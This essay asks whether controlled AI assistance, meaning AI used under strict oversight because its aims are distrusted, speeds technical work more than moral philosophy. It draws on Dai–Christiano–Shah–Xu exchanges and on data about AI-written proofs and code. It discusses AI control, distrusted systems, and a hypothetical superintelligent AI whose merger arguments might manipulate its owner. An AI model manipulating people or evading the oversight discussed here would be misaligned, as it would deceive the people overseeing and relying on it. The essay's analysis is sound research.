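# Does controlled AI assistance speed up technical work more than moral and philosophical work?

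## The concern and the terms needed to discuss it

How far people can rely on an AI system for a given kind of work depends partly on whether they can check what it produces. An overseer who distrusts a system's aims can still use a program it writes to sort names alphabetically, because she can run the program on a few hundred lists and check that each comes out in order with no name missing. If she asks the same system how much weight a government should give to people who will live three centuries from now, compared with people alive today, the answer may read well and its premises may seem plausible, but she has no comparable test to run on it.

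If people keep powerful AI systems under close oversight because they cannot be sure of the systems' goals, they would mainly use them for work they can check, such as code, proofs and experimental results. Ethics and the study of philosophical method would get less help, so technological power would grow faster than people's understanding of what is worth doing with it. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, a post from April 2026, gives two examples of mistakes that could follow: people might hand the universe over to digital minds that are not conscious, or fail to treat digital minds with the dignity they deserve.

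Oversight is only one possible cause of such a lag. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has warned for several years that AI could be worse at philosophy than at other things, partly because training needs fast and cheap feedback, which philosophy does not provide. The question remains open. In June 2026 the research organisation Forethought interviewed him for *Could AI help solve philosophy?* about whether the wisdom of the best AI systems must lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

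### Controlled AI assistance

Controlled AI assistance is the use of AI under limits and review strict enough that safety does not depend on the AI having good aims. It is meant to let people get useful work from a system before they know whether its aims are good. But they then cannot rely on a common reason for accepting someone's work, which is confidence in the person who did it.

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) explains why that matters. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and Carlsmith, a philosopher, asks how anyone would evaluate such research if AI did it. He distinguishes evaluating the output from evaluating the process that produced it. Given a string theory textbook by a group of professors, for example, a reader who knows the physics can work through the equations, and one who doesn't can still ask who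 the professors are and how they wrote the book. Most evaluation in practice combines the two. People rely a good deal on process when they evaluate a colleague's work, because they often have good evidence that the colleague is trying to do sound research. That evidence may be harder to get with AI, in which case evaluators have to rely more on inspecting the output.

How much an overseer's initial distrust matters depends on how well she can check the work. Let *O* be her odds, before any check, that a piece of work is sound. If a check passes all sound work and a fraction *f* of unsound work, her odds after the work passes are *O/f*. For example, a sorting program that goes wrong on one list in ten would pass a test on a hundred randomly chosen lists with probability 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. Suppose an overseer starts with odds of 1 to 100 that the program is sound,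 and fears only faults at least that common. If the program passes the test, her odds rise to more than 370 to 1, so her initial distrust hardly matters.

She checks the answer about future people by reading it carefully and thinking about it. Suppose, for illustration, that careful reading lets through half of all unsound arguments. Her odds then improve from 1:100 to 1:50, so whether she should accept the answer still depends almost entirely on how much she trusts the source. When a check is weak, she can accept only about as much as she would have accepted on trust, and under controlled assistance she has little trust in the source.

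### What makes work checkable

Work is checkable if people can test its results easily and reliably by proof, program test, experiment or measurement. Hard-to-check work has no such test, and people judge it mainly by thinking it over. Carlsmith uses the term "conceptual research" for research that neither experiments nor formal methods can easily evaluate. It includes philosophy, and most of it is hard to check.

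Checkability comes in degrees. The tasks below run from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Task | How people check the result | What the check costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem in a formal language | A proof-checking program goes through every step | Little computing time; someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches the intended one |
| Writing a sorting program | They run it on many lists | Minutes; a fault that appears on one list in a million will probably escape |
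| Finding out whether a drug lowers blood pressure | They run a controlled trial and measure | Months or years, and a great deal of money; rare side effects may escape |
| Forecasting what a new tax will do to employment over ten years | They wait and compare | Ten years; nobody observes the same decade without the tax |
| Deciding how to weigh future people against present ones | They think it over and argue | No agreed outcome would settle it |

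A track record is another, indirect check, because it is evidence about the work only through being evidence about its source. Someone who has to act on a ten-year forecast today can ask how the forecaster's earlier predictions turned out. But a source can build a track record only if its earlier answers are eventually shown to be right or wrong. This happens slowly and imperfectly for tax forecasts. It hardly happens for answers about future people, since there is no agreed list of past answers that proved correct. In a comment on his own essay, Carlsmith says human evaluation has a decent track record in fields such as biology, physics and computer science, or at least a better one than in philosophy and futurism.

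The same lack shows up when people try to score AI systems. Researchers measure technical progress with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with an agreed way of marking them, for abilities from question answering to emotion recognition. LaCroix and Luccioni point out that ethics has no set of benchmarks and no commonly accepted way of measuring how ethical a system is. Systems that outdo people would make the difficulty worse. In another interview, Forethought raises the question of whether anyone could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, given how hard it is to evaluate philosophy beyond one's own level.

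A single field can contain both work that is easy to check and work that is hard to check. A programmer can test whether code runs correctly today, but whether its design will still be easy to change in five years is a matter of judgement. Philosophy contains a good deal of logic, and a reader can often verify that a conclusion follows from its premises without trusting whoever wrote the argument. If readers can judge arguments entirely on their own merits, a distrusted author does no harm. This is a serious reply to the concern, but an incomplete one, because a reader can confirm that the steps are valid and still be unsure whether the premises are true, or whether the author left out a consideration that would have changed her mind. Technical work has such gaps too, though a failed test or a surprising measurement will often expose them.

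### Moral philosophy, reflective equilibrium and metaphilosophy

Moral philosophy is the study of what people ought to do and what is good or bad. Its questions include how to weigh future people against present ones and whether the interests of insects count.

Much work on such questions uses reflective equilibrium, a method named by the philosopher John Rawls. A person repeatedly adjusts her general principles and her judgements about particular cases until they all fit together. Suppose she starts with the principle that a harm counts 3 per cent less for every year it lies in the future. If buried waste will kill people in 500 years, her principle makes one death today as bad as about four million deaths then. She cannot accept this, so she decides instead that a harm counts the same whenever it happens. But if future people vastly outnumber the living, the new principle seems to require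 the living to accept poverty for the sake of a small benefit to each of their successors, and this troubles her too. She may now add a limit on what one generation owes to the rest, or she may decide that her reaction was selfish and give it up.

This method has no obvious rival as a way of thinking, but it is a weak check on somebody else's answer. Two careful people can start with different judgements and reach different but coherent sets of views, and the method gives no further way to choose between them. The cases a person happens to consider, and their order, can also affect her conclusions. If an AI system supplies the cases, its output can change the judgements she would use to evaluate that output, whereas a sorting program doesn't change the lists used to test it.

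Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophical questions are, how they get answered and what counts as progress on them. Its questions include whether reflective equilibrium is a good method and what to make of lasting disagreement. For example, philosophers still disagree about duties to future people. That might mean that the question is hard, that their method is poor, or that there is no single answer. Someone who knew which of these was true could judge an AI system's claim to have settled the question much better.

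Dai, in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, describes philosophy as what people do with questions for which they have no other established method. In mathematics, a proof settles a dispute, perhaps after a couple of extra rounds of finding and fixing flaws, but in philosophy there may be no fixed number of rounds that would settle every dispute. Dai compares philosophy to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's idealised computer that can change what it has already printed. The machine solves a problem if it eventually stops making changes and the text it leaves is correct. Nothing indicates when it has stopped for good, so an onlooker cannot know whether the current answer is final.

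Dai does not think this is hopeless. He says people once used philosophy to attack scientific problems one at a time, and later used it to work out the scientific method, which let them handle such problems much faster. In an earlier essay, *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, he describes solving metaphilosophy as understanding philosophical reasoning as well as people understand mathematical reasoning.

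Readers disputed his picture. One commented that philosophy is good at posing questions and narrowing them until another science can handle them, but very bad at answering them. Another objected that philosophy is the parent discipline, from which fields split off once people understand them well enough. On either view there is a selection effect, because questions tend to leave philosophy once people find a way to test them, as those of physics did, and the ones still called philosophy are those nobody can yet test. A question that is hard to check now may therefore become easier to check later.

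### Differential intellectual progress

The idea that some kinds of progress should come before others predates the present concern. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that people speed up technologies that reduce risk and slow those that increase it. According to the EA Forum's *Differential progress*, he offered this as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, reports that the idea has drawn particular interest in recent years in connection with synthetic biology and artificial superintelligence.

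Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the proposal from technologies to knowledge in general. They defined differential intellectual progress as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". Applied to AI, this requires work on the philosophical, scientific and technological problems of safety to outpace work on capability. LessWrong's *Differential intellectual progress*, a short reference entry, argues that a safe advanced AI needs both the capability and a theory of how to make it safe, whereas an unsafe one needs only the capability, so capability that arrives without the theory raises the risk. The entry counts faster computers and more efficient algorithms as risk-increasing, and computer security as risk-reducing. Computer security is also fairly checkable work, so a bias towards checkable work is not automatically a bias towards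 danger. Treating checkable work as if it were all risk-increasing would overstate the concern.

Brian Tomasik took the idea beyond AI in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing future suffering. He wants wisdom to gain on technology, and by wisdom he means philosophical sophistication, a cosmopolitan outlook and institutions for cooperation. He asks the reader to imagine that people in the Middle Ages had developed technology very rapidly, to the verge of general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would also have improved quickly, but they would have made worse decisions without the centuries of further learning that people really had. Tomasik cares about how much wisdom a society gains for each step in its economic or technological power, and whether it gains more when the steps come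 slowly.

The example assumes that wisdom comes largely with time. If it comes mainly with wealth, trade and easy communication, a faster Middle Ages would have lost less, and Tomasik concedes much of this. The internet made Wikipedia possible, and general education speeds up both technology and wisdom. Waiting also has dangers, such as a new cold war. He warns that matters could get worse if the people pursuing fast breakthroughs kept their pace while everyone else slowed down to think. He presents his conclusion as a broad generalisation with many exceptions.

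Tomasik was mostly concerned with what people choose to encourage, such as whether a cousin should study physics and philosophy or electrical engineering. Controlled AI assistance could shift progress towards technology without anyone choosing it, because careful people won't rely on AI output they cannot check.

To judge whether controlled AI assistance speeds up technical work more than moral and philosophical work, we first need to state the concern in a form that evidence could count against. We can then measure how much AI speeds up technical work and how much it adds to moral and philosophical work. If technical work is pulling ahead, we need to know why, because AI might lag in philosophy even without strict oversight, in which case relaxing the oversight would gain little. The next questions are whether people could extend their trust to work that is hard to check and, if they could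 not, how much harm a widening lead would do them. We need to estimate that harm before choosing a response, because its size could justify anything from leaving things alone to slowing technical work down.

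## How to state the claim so that it can be tested

Discussions of AI and philosophy often run three claims together.

- Claim A: technical progress is faster than moral and philosophical progress.
- Claim B: the gap between them grows faster with AI than it would without AI.
- Claim C: the gap grows faster when people keep AI under control than when they rely on it without such checks.

Only claim C is about control. Claim A could be true of a world with no computers in it.

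Evidence for one claim can look like evidence for another. For example, the fact that AI systems write working programs but have settled no question in ethics supports claim A. It is only weak evidence for claim B, because people without AI also wrote working programs and left most of ethics unsettled. Supporting B would require evidence that AI has widened that gap. Even then, oversight might not be responsible, because AI might simply be bad at ethics.

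Claim C can also be true when claim B is false. AI might help philosophy more than it helps technology, but still less than it would have if people had relied on it freely. Philosophy would then be better placed than before AI, and the objection to control would be that it wasted an opportunity.

### Differences and ratios

Claims B and C can be true on one measure of the gap and false on another. The figures below are invented. Without AI, technology advances 4 units a year and philosophy advances 1.

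| Case | Technology per year | Philosophy per year | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| AI doubles both | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| AI doubles technology and triples philosophy | 8 | 3 | 5 | 2.67 |

If technology advances 4 units a year and philosophy advances 1, and AI doubles both rates, the ratio stays at 4 but the yearly difference rises from 3 to 6. If AI triples philosophy's rate and only doubles technology's, the ratio falls to about 2.7, but the difference still rises to 5. AI would have to multiply philosophy's rate by five to keep the difference at 3 while doubling technology's. Anyone who measures by the difference will therefore tend to find claim B true wherever technology started well ahead.

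The difference also depends on the choice of units, and nobody knows how much progress in ethics equals one better engine. Suppose someone counts philosophy in units a quarter of the size, so that it advances 4 a year without AI and 12 when AI triples it. Technology's lead then goes from 0 to −4 instead of from 3 to 5. The ratio falls by a third with either unit, because AI multiplies it by the speed-up in technology divided by the speed-up in philosophy, and each speed-up compares a field only with itself. Researchers can therefore test claims B and C using the ratio, without putting ethics and engineering on one scale. Claim A does need a common scale, so it is the hardest of the three to state exactly, though it may seem the most obvious.

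The difference is still meaningful if technology and philosophy are linked in a known way. For example, if each unit of technology raises one new moral question and each unit of philosophy settles one, the difference is how much the backlog of unanswered questions grows each year. Someone worried about that backlog has a reason to use the difference, but she should say what the link is.

For claim C, the ratio and the difference can change in opposite directions. Suppose that AI triples progress in both fields when people rely on it without checks, raising technology from 4 to 12 and philosophy from 1 to 3. Under control, the same AI doubles technology to 8 and leaves philosophy at 1. Control has then raised the ratio from 4 to 8 and lowered the difference from 9 to 7. The difference falls only because control slows both fields, so the ratio is the better measure of whether control favours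 technical work.

A fair test of claim C must also keep the standard of acceptance fixed. The speed-up is measured in accepted work, and people who drop their checks will accept more of everything, including bad arguments. If all of that counted as progress, claim C would be true almost by definition. The test should count only work that the same careful judges would later uphold, whether or not people used checks when they first accepted it.

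### Whether philosophy is fast enough

A fourth question is whether philosophy progresses fast enough to inform decisions by the time they have to be made. This is separate from whether the gap is growing, because a growing gap can be harmless and even a steady gap can be disastrous.

When technological progress sets the deadline for a decision, whether a society is ready depends on how much AI speeds up philosophy relative to technology. Suppose a society must decide how to treat digital minds once technology has advanced 40 units, and it needs 10 units of philosophy to decide well. Without AI, it reaches both amounts in ten years. If AI doubles the speed of both fields, it reaches them in five. If AI doubles the speed of technology alone, the decision still comes after five years, but the society has only half the philosophy it needs.

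Some deadlines are fixed dates that don't depend on how fast technology advances. If the same society must settle the matter at a constitutional convention in eight years, it will have 8 units of philosophy without AI, which is too few, and 16 if AI doubles the speed of both fields. If AI doubled the speed of technology alone, the society would be no less ready than without AI, even though the gap had grown by either measure.

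The time philosophy needs is very uncertain. A comment in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a thread of brief posts, estimates that solving metaphilosophy will take several decades or more, judging from comparable fields such as the philosophy of mathematics. In the discussion of *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai considered a "long reflection", a period in which people halt technological progress and work on philosophical problems before they settle space, and thought it fairly likely to take at least a hundred years. If a century is right, even AI that tripled the pace of philosophy would leave more than thirty years of work. Then the fourth question could have a bad answer even if claims B and C were both false.

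People also disagree about how much philosophy a good decision needs. A commenter, William_S, distinguished solving philosophical problems well enough for a pretty good future from solving them well enough for the best one. The first might be fairly easy even if the second is nearly impossible. Dai accepted that there was a significant chance of this, but thought it unwise to rely on that chance when the aim was to reduce the risk of catastrophe. William_S came to accept the case for more work on philosophy, because a great deal of value might otherwise be lost, but did not accept that a pretty good future was doomed without it.

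### Dai and Christiano

Claim B came up in the comments on Armstrong (2016), *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, a post about inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which an AI system infers what people want from what they do. Armstrong pointed out that such a system would have to do moral philosophy well, as a human would, although nobody can define what that means. Dai asked whether the people who proposed these methods understood this difficulty. A commenter who had worked on the methods replied that few people thought of moral philosophy as a separate activity that would gain less from AI, and that people instead expected AI assistants to help with essentially every task.

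Dai answered that this was what worried him. He said the activities that had gained most from computers, or gained first, were those people understood best in mathematical or computational terms, such as scientific computation, the search for proofs, and chess. He expected moral philosophy to be among the last to gain much, because it is hard to understand what people are doing when they try to work out their values, and hard even to recognise a correct solution.

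The prediction rests on two reasons, which support different claims. The first is that people cannot describe moral reasoning well enough to build a machine that does it. If that is true, AI will be bad at philosophy with or without oversight, which would support only claim B. The second is that people cannot recognise a correct answer. If that is true, they may be unable to use good philosophy even when a machine produces it, and strict checks would then make a difference. The first reason is also a weaker guide to the future than it used to be, because systems trained on large amounts of text learn to do things that nobody has described mathematically. A pattern drawn from chess programs and numerical computation may not hold for them.

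Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that Dai overestimated how unequally AI would help different activities, though he did not hold this view very firmly. He granted that AI might affect progress in physical technology and in philosophy differently. He thought philosophical mistakes would do only modest direct harm over the next century. He was much more confident that metaphilosophy and AI control were separate problems, and that concern about metaphilosophy should not make him less enthusiastic about his approach to AI control.

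Christiano used "AI control" to mean the general problem of getting AI systems to do what their operators want. The phrase now often refers to the narrower task of staying safe while using systems that may have bad aims. His argument for keeping the problems separate therefore does not rebut claim C, which is about a side effect of the narrower task.

He defended the separation at more length in another exchange with Dai, about a scheme of his own. He asked Dai to imagine an employee who is bad at philosophy but thinks a hundred times faster than his employer. The employee could still leave philosophical questions to her. Answering them would now be slow compared with everything else, so she might have to act on rough guesses, but the damage would depend on how urgently she needed the answers.

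Dai doubted that the employee would know when to ask. He said most people have little idea that they should be uncertain about ethics or decision theory, and new philosophical problems may appear that nobody yet recognises as philosophical. He also described an owner whose AI receives an offer to merge with another AI system, along with arguments that the merger is fair and safe. Her AI cannot fully evaluate these arguments, and it warns her not to read them herself because a superintelligent AI wrote them and they might manipulate her. Every second she spends thinking weakens her bargaining position. Christiano said he had not thought of bargaining this way and wanted to consider it further, but he still did not expect the disadvantage to be large.

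Dai and Christiano ended up closer than their opening remarks suggest. Dai said he did not mean to discourage Christiano and knew of no approach that would be a more productive use of Christiano's time. They still disagreed about how large the effect in claim B would be and how much harm it would do. The merger example belongs under the fourth question because the owner has to decide before she can think the decision through.

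### Dai and Shah

*The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, which Dai posted in February 2019, starts from the premise that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. Dai had at first seen only three ways for AI to go well in this respect. People could solve the important problems in advance and program in the answers, they could solve metaphilosophy and program that in, or AI could learn philosophical reasoning from people or from simulations of them. Others had since suggested two more routes, the long reflection and corrigible AI, which accepts correction and leaves its users in charge. On the corrigible AI route, some users would care about philosophy, and their AI systems would keep them safe until they had worked out the answers. Dai thought something was likely to go wrong on every route.

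Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, posted the opinion he planned to publish in a newsletter. He was most optimistic about the fifth route, and expected that overseers who cared about these questions would solve them once AI was aligned. Dai objected that AI might corrupt the users' values, deliberately or by accident, before they finished. Shah asked why the overseers could not work on metaphilosophy together with a corrigible AI, which ought to make the task easier than it is now. Dai answered that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, and that if people had made little progress on it by the time AI reached human level, AI would probably not help much, especially compared with how much it would speed up technology.

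Shah then noticed that he had been conflating two claims. He said he had probably agreed with Dai in the past because he took the claim to be that technology would advance faster than philosophy (claim A). He now thought the important claim was that the gap between them would grow faster with AI than without it (claim B). He was no longer sure that this was true, and he asked Dai for arguments for it.

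Shah also gave a reason to expect the opposite. He said that humans are good at technology and bad at philosophy, and that AI would probably be similar. But animals have some capacity for technology and none for philosophy, which suggests that humans are only just capable of philosophy and that AI has more room to improve on them there. He called these intuitions extremely fragile and probably wrong. The argument is weak as it stands, because being barely capable of philosophy doesn't show that improvement will come easily. But it does show that claim B doesn't follow from claim A, because help may add most in the weaker field.

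Dai replied that the most obvious way to speed up philosophy with machine learning seemed to him riskier than leaving the work to people, and that nobody had proposed a better one. Unless someone did, people would have to either accept a gap that grew faster or take extra risk. This is already close to claim C, because the gap grows when people are cautious, and they could avoid that by being less cautious. Dai added that developers might neglect philosophical ability because there is more money in technical ability, a cause unrelated to caution.

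Shah doubted that philosophy would be unusually hard for AI. Most technology also depends on experiments in the physical world, which yield little data and are hard to automate, while philosophers have left a great deal of writing that AI can learn from. If developers produced AI in roughly the way evolution produced humans, he expected it to have similar strengths and weaknesses to humans, so his first guess was that neither field would speed up more than the other.

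Dai's answer was that technology has ground truths, which are facts people can test a result against, such as the outcome of an experiment or whether a bridge stands. Simulations come close to providing them. Philosophy has no counterpart. Even a few such tests make it much harder for technical work to go "off the rails", so people can apply machine learning to it more aggressively. The argument holds even if AI is equally good at both fields, because people would still notice its technical mistakes sooner.

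Shah accepted this for AI that works directly on technical or philosophical problems. But if AI has to work through human reasoning, as in schemes where people break a hard question into parts and AI helps with each, he thought Dai's point was a reason to be pessimistic about solving metaphilosophy. He did not think it showed that technology would gain more than philosophy, or at least he thought that would depend on intuitions that people were unlikely to agree on.

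Dai conceded that he could not rule out AI developing philosophical ability, since humans had developed it for reasons nobody understands, but he thought it risky to count on this. He also asked how anyone who had not solved metaphilosophy would know whether an AI that seemed to help with philosophy was helping or leading people astray. Shah called the risk of relying on an unexplained ability a strong argument for Dai's position. Shah remained optimistic, but he had already taken his optimism out of the newsletter because he had no good arguments for it.

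Neither Dai nor Shah established claim B. Dai gave a mechanism that could widen the gap, and Shah gave reasons why it might not widen, most of which were guesses by his own account. In the same discussion, Dai said that moral progress would have a better chance of keeping up with technology without AI, but that he would still be quite concerned. So in Dai's view, AI makes an existing problem worse, and the world would not necessarily be safe even if Shah were right about claim B.

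### How control entered the argument

Claim C appears most clearly in Dai's later exchange with Mark Xu, an alignment researcher who urged many of his colleagues to move to AI control, a term Xu used in its narrower sense. Dai replied that controlled systems could help with the parts of alignment that are easy to verify. He thought the parts that are philosophically confusing and hard to verify would still hold up progress on alignment as a whole, because people could not trust what the systems produced there. He feared that some people would be persuaded to trust it anyway.

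Dai was talking about alignment research, and applying his point to moral philosophy is a further step. In *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects his exchanges, one commenter denies that alignment needs any philosophical progress. The commenter separates the technical problem of whether people can give an AI system goals it will reliably follow from the question of which goals to give it. If the commenter is right, control may do little to hold back alignment research. But which goals to choose is a moral question, and claim C could still be true of it.

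Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI control, disputed a different part of the argument. He thought that a lot of useful alignment work needs no philosophical breakthrough, and he doubted that judging the rest is as hard as Dai supposed. Overseers might have to examine only a small part of what the systems produce. He also described how people could use large amounts of controlled AI labour to build systems that they trust enough to consult on the hard questions as well. Claim C might then be true over the first five years and false over twenty, because the early technical lead would have made later help with philosophy possible. Any test of the claim therefore has to specify a time period.

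Xu replied that he planned to put off philosophically confusing questions until the long reflection, and to use control to help keep options open until then. He could accept all of claim C and still favour control, if the questions can wait. So his disagreement with Dai is about the fourth question.

In the 2026 interview, which also bears on that question, Forethought asked Dai whether a good future requires people to converge on philosophical answers or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. If institutions can manage lasting disagreement, fewer philosophical questions need to be answered by a certain time, and a given gap between technical and philosophical progress does less harm.

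What AI systems can do is different from what people can use. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog gives reasons to think that AI could do good philosophy, but grants that nobody can generally verify the answers. If that is right, claim B becomes less likely for AI that people rely on freely, and claim C becomes more likely, because strict overseers would reject good philosophy that they couldn't recognise.

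## How to measure the speed-up in technical work

The speed-up is the amount of accepted work a field produces per hour of human time with AI, divided by the same figure without AI. Few studies measure exactly that. Most count something easier, such as lines of code, manuscripts or proposed changes to a program, and the speed-up they find depends a good deal on what they count.

### Output produced, accepted and used

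Suppose a programmer starts using an AI system and writes three times as much code. Her colleagues accept only twice as many of her changes, because they reject some and have no time to review others. The company releases only a third more versions of its product, because each version still has to wait for design decisions and testing. Customers use the product no more than before. Someone could correctly report that AI tripled her output, doubled it, raised it by a third or left it unchanged, depending on what they counted.

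The speed-up should be measured by accepted output per hour of human work, including the time people spend checking. Suppose a programmer works 40 hours a week and her accepted output doubles with AI assistance, but her colleagues now spend 30 hours a week reviewing her code instead of 10. Total human time rises from 50 hours to 70, or 1.4 times as much, so the speed-up is 2 divided by 1.4, or about 1.4.

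The standard of acceptance also has to stay fixed, but reviewers with too much to read may start approving changes after a glance. Counting only results that matter would avoid the problem, but it can take years to learn which results those are, and people may disagree about them even then.

### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematics is the easiest technical work to check when a computer can verify the proof. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports OpenAI's claims that it gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the average selected result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts fall into 372 families, and a family may contain several proofs of one result as well as its consequences, so counting manuscripts gives nearly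 twice as many achievements as counting families. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, so neither count gives a success rate.

Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. A Lean proof has to justify every step, including those mathematicians would call obvious in a written paper. A small program at the core of Lean then checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and what came before. An author who cannot yet prove a step can write "sorry" instead, and Lean will carry on but mark the proof as incomplete. When OpenAI released ten earlier results in August, Quartz (2026) reported that their Lean proofs contained no "sorry".

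Someone must still check that the formal statement is the intended one. Suppose a system claims to have proved that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but its formal definition of a prime accidentally includes every odd number. The proof is then trivial, since any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean will accept it, even though it doesn't prove the claim about actual primes.

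OpenAI's best-known result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid motion, has a milder mismatch. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does represent a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem may well be right, but Lean has not checked the argument that mathematicians will read in the paper to learn why it is true.

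About 42 per cent of the main results in the October release have a Lean proof. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and admits that some results without a Lean proof may contain faults, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more.

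The withdrawals and revisions affect about 2.4 per cent of the manuscripts. That figure is not an error rate, because some revisions only clarified a text and experts have yet to verify many of the other manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, with some errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs that nobody has put into Lean. Those proofs will take time to read. Melissa Lee of Monash University reports that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

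Correct results can also be less important than they look. Scientific American describes a result from Astra, another OpenAI model, that mathematicians found less new than it had first appeared. Its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Journal review tests both correctness and interest, but more slowly. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), Axiom Math, a start-up whose system writes its proofs in Lean, says that five leading journals have accepted human-written articles containing its proofs.

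These numbers alone are not enough to calculate a speed-up. Someone would also have to record the hours mathematicians spend choosing problems, checking that the formal statements match the intended ones, and reading the proofs, then estimate what they would have proved in those hours without AI. The speed-up could be very large for results with a sound Lean proof, since some of the problems had been open for decades. Claimed results that experts still need to read increase the number of results produced much more than the number accepted.

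### Software

Programmers usually submit work as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared program that colleagues can review before they merge it. Automatic tests catch many faults, but someone still has to judge whether the change is sensible.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company, who opened 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average number per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

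Some of that rise might have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after first using AI with the change over the same months among co-workers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent. The gain was only about 12 per cent at first, but it grew with use. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, and neither was statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use, but they say the direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

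The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers were not simply cutting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But reviewers could not keep up, as the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before and only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

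The table multiplies these shares by the number of pull requests per developer to show roughly how the gain depends on the standard of acceptance.

| Pull requests counted | Per month, early 2025 | Per month, April 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21.2 | 44.3 | 2.1 |
| Those that a human reviewed | 18.9 | 30.1 | 1.6 |
| Those on which a human reviewer commented | 8.3 | 9.3 | 1.1 |

Most of the doubling disappears if a change counts as accepted only when a reviewer commented on it. That standard is probably too strict, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, and AI reviewers also catch faults. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality but doesn't rule out slower damage, such as code that gradually becomes harder to maintain.

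Other evidence on review is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Human reviewers looked at about 80 per cent of the pull requests without detectable AI use, and the typical rate for those with AI use was 8.1 percentage points lower. The difference disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may come from a few people who submit a lot of AI-written code. When people review AI-written code, it can take more of their time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

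What happens after review also matters. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use. They compared changes in activity between developers who adopted AI tools and similar developers who had not. They measured coding activity in commits, which are saved changes to a project. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of commits by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work with the programmer brought the total gain to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 per cent.

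But MIT Sloan reports that the same developers started only 50 per cent more projects and released only 30 per cent more software. LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026) gives different figures, 741 per cent more code and 20 per cent more releases. The exact numbers are therefore uncertain, but in both accounts releases rose far less than code. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps and no rise in total use.

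They explain the drop by the human steps between writing code and releasing it, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and at zero neither could replace the other at all. To see what 0.25 implies, let *A* be AI effort, *H* human effort and *Y* output, all starting at 1. If both kinds of effort have equal weight, a simplification for illustration, the standard formula is

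1/*Y*³ = ½(1/*A*³ + 1/*H*³).

Multiplying AI effort by 2.8 while human effort stays the same raises output by about 24 per cent. Unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26 per cent, because the human steps would then limit output.

### Research scored by a benchmark

In some research, nobody knows the answer in advance, but a program can score each attempt. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on this kind of work in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery of the user, out of small language models. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, so the results are partly a company's report on its own model.

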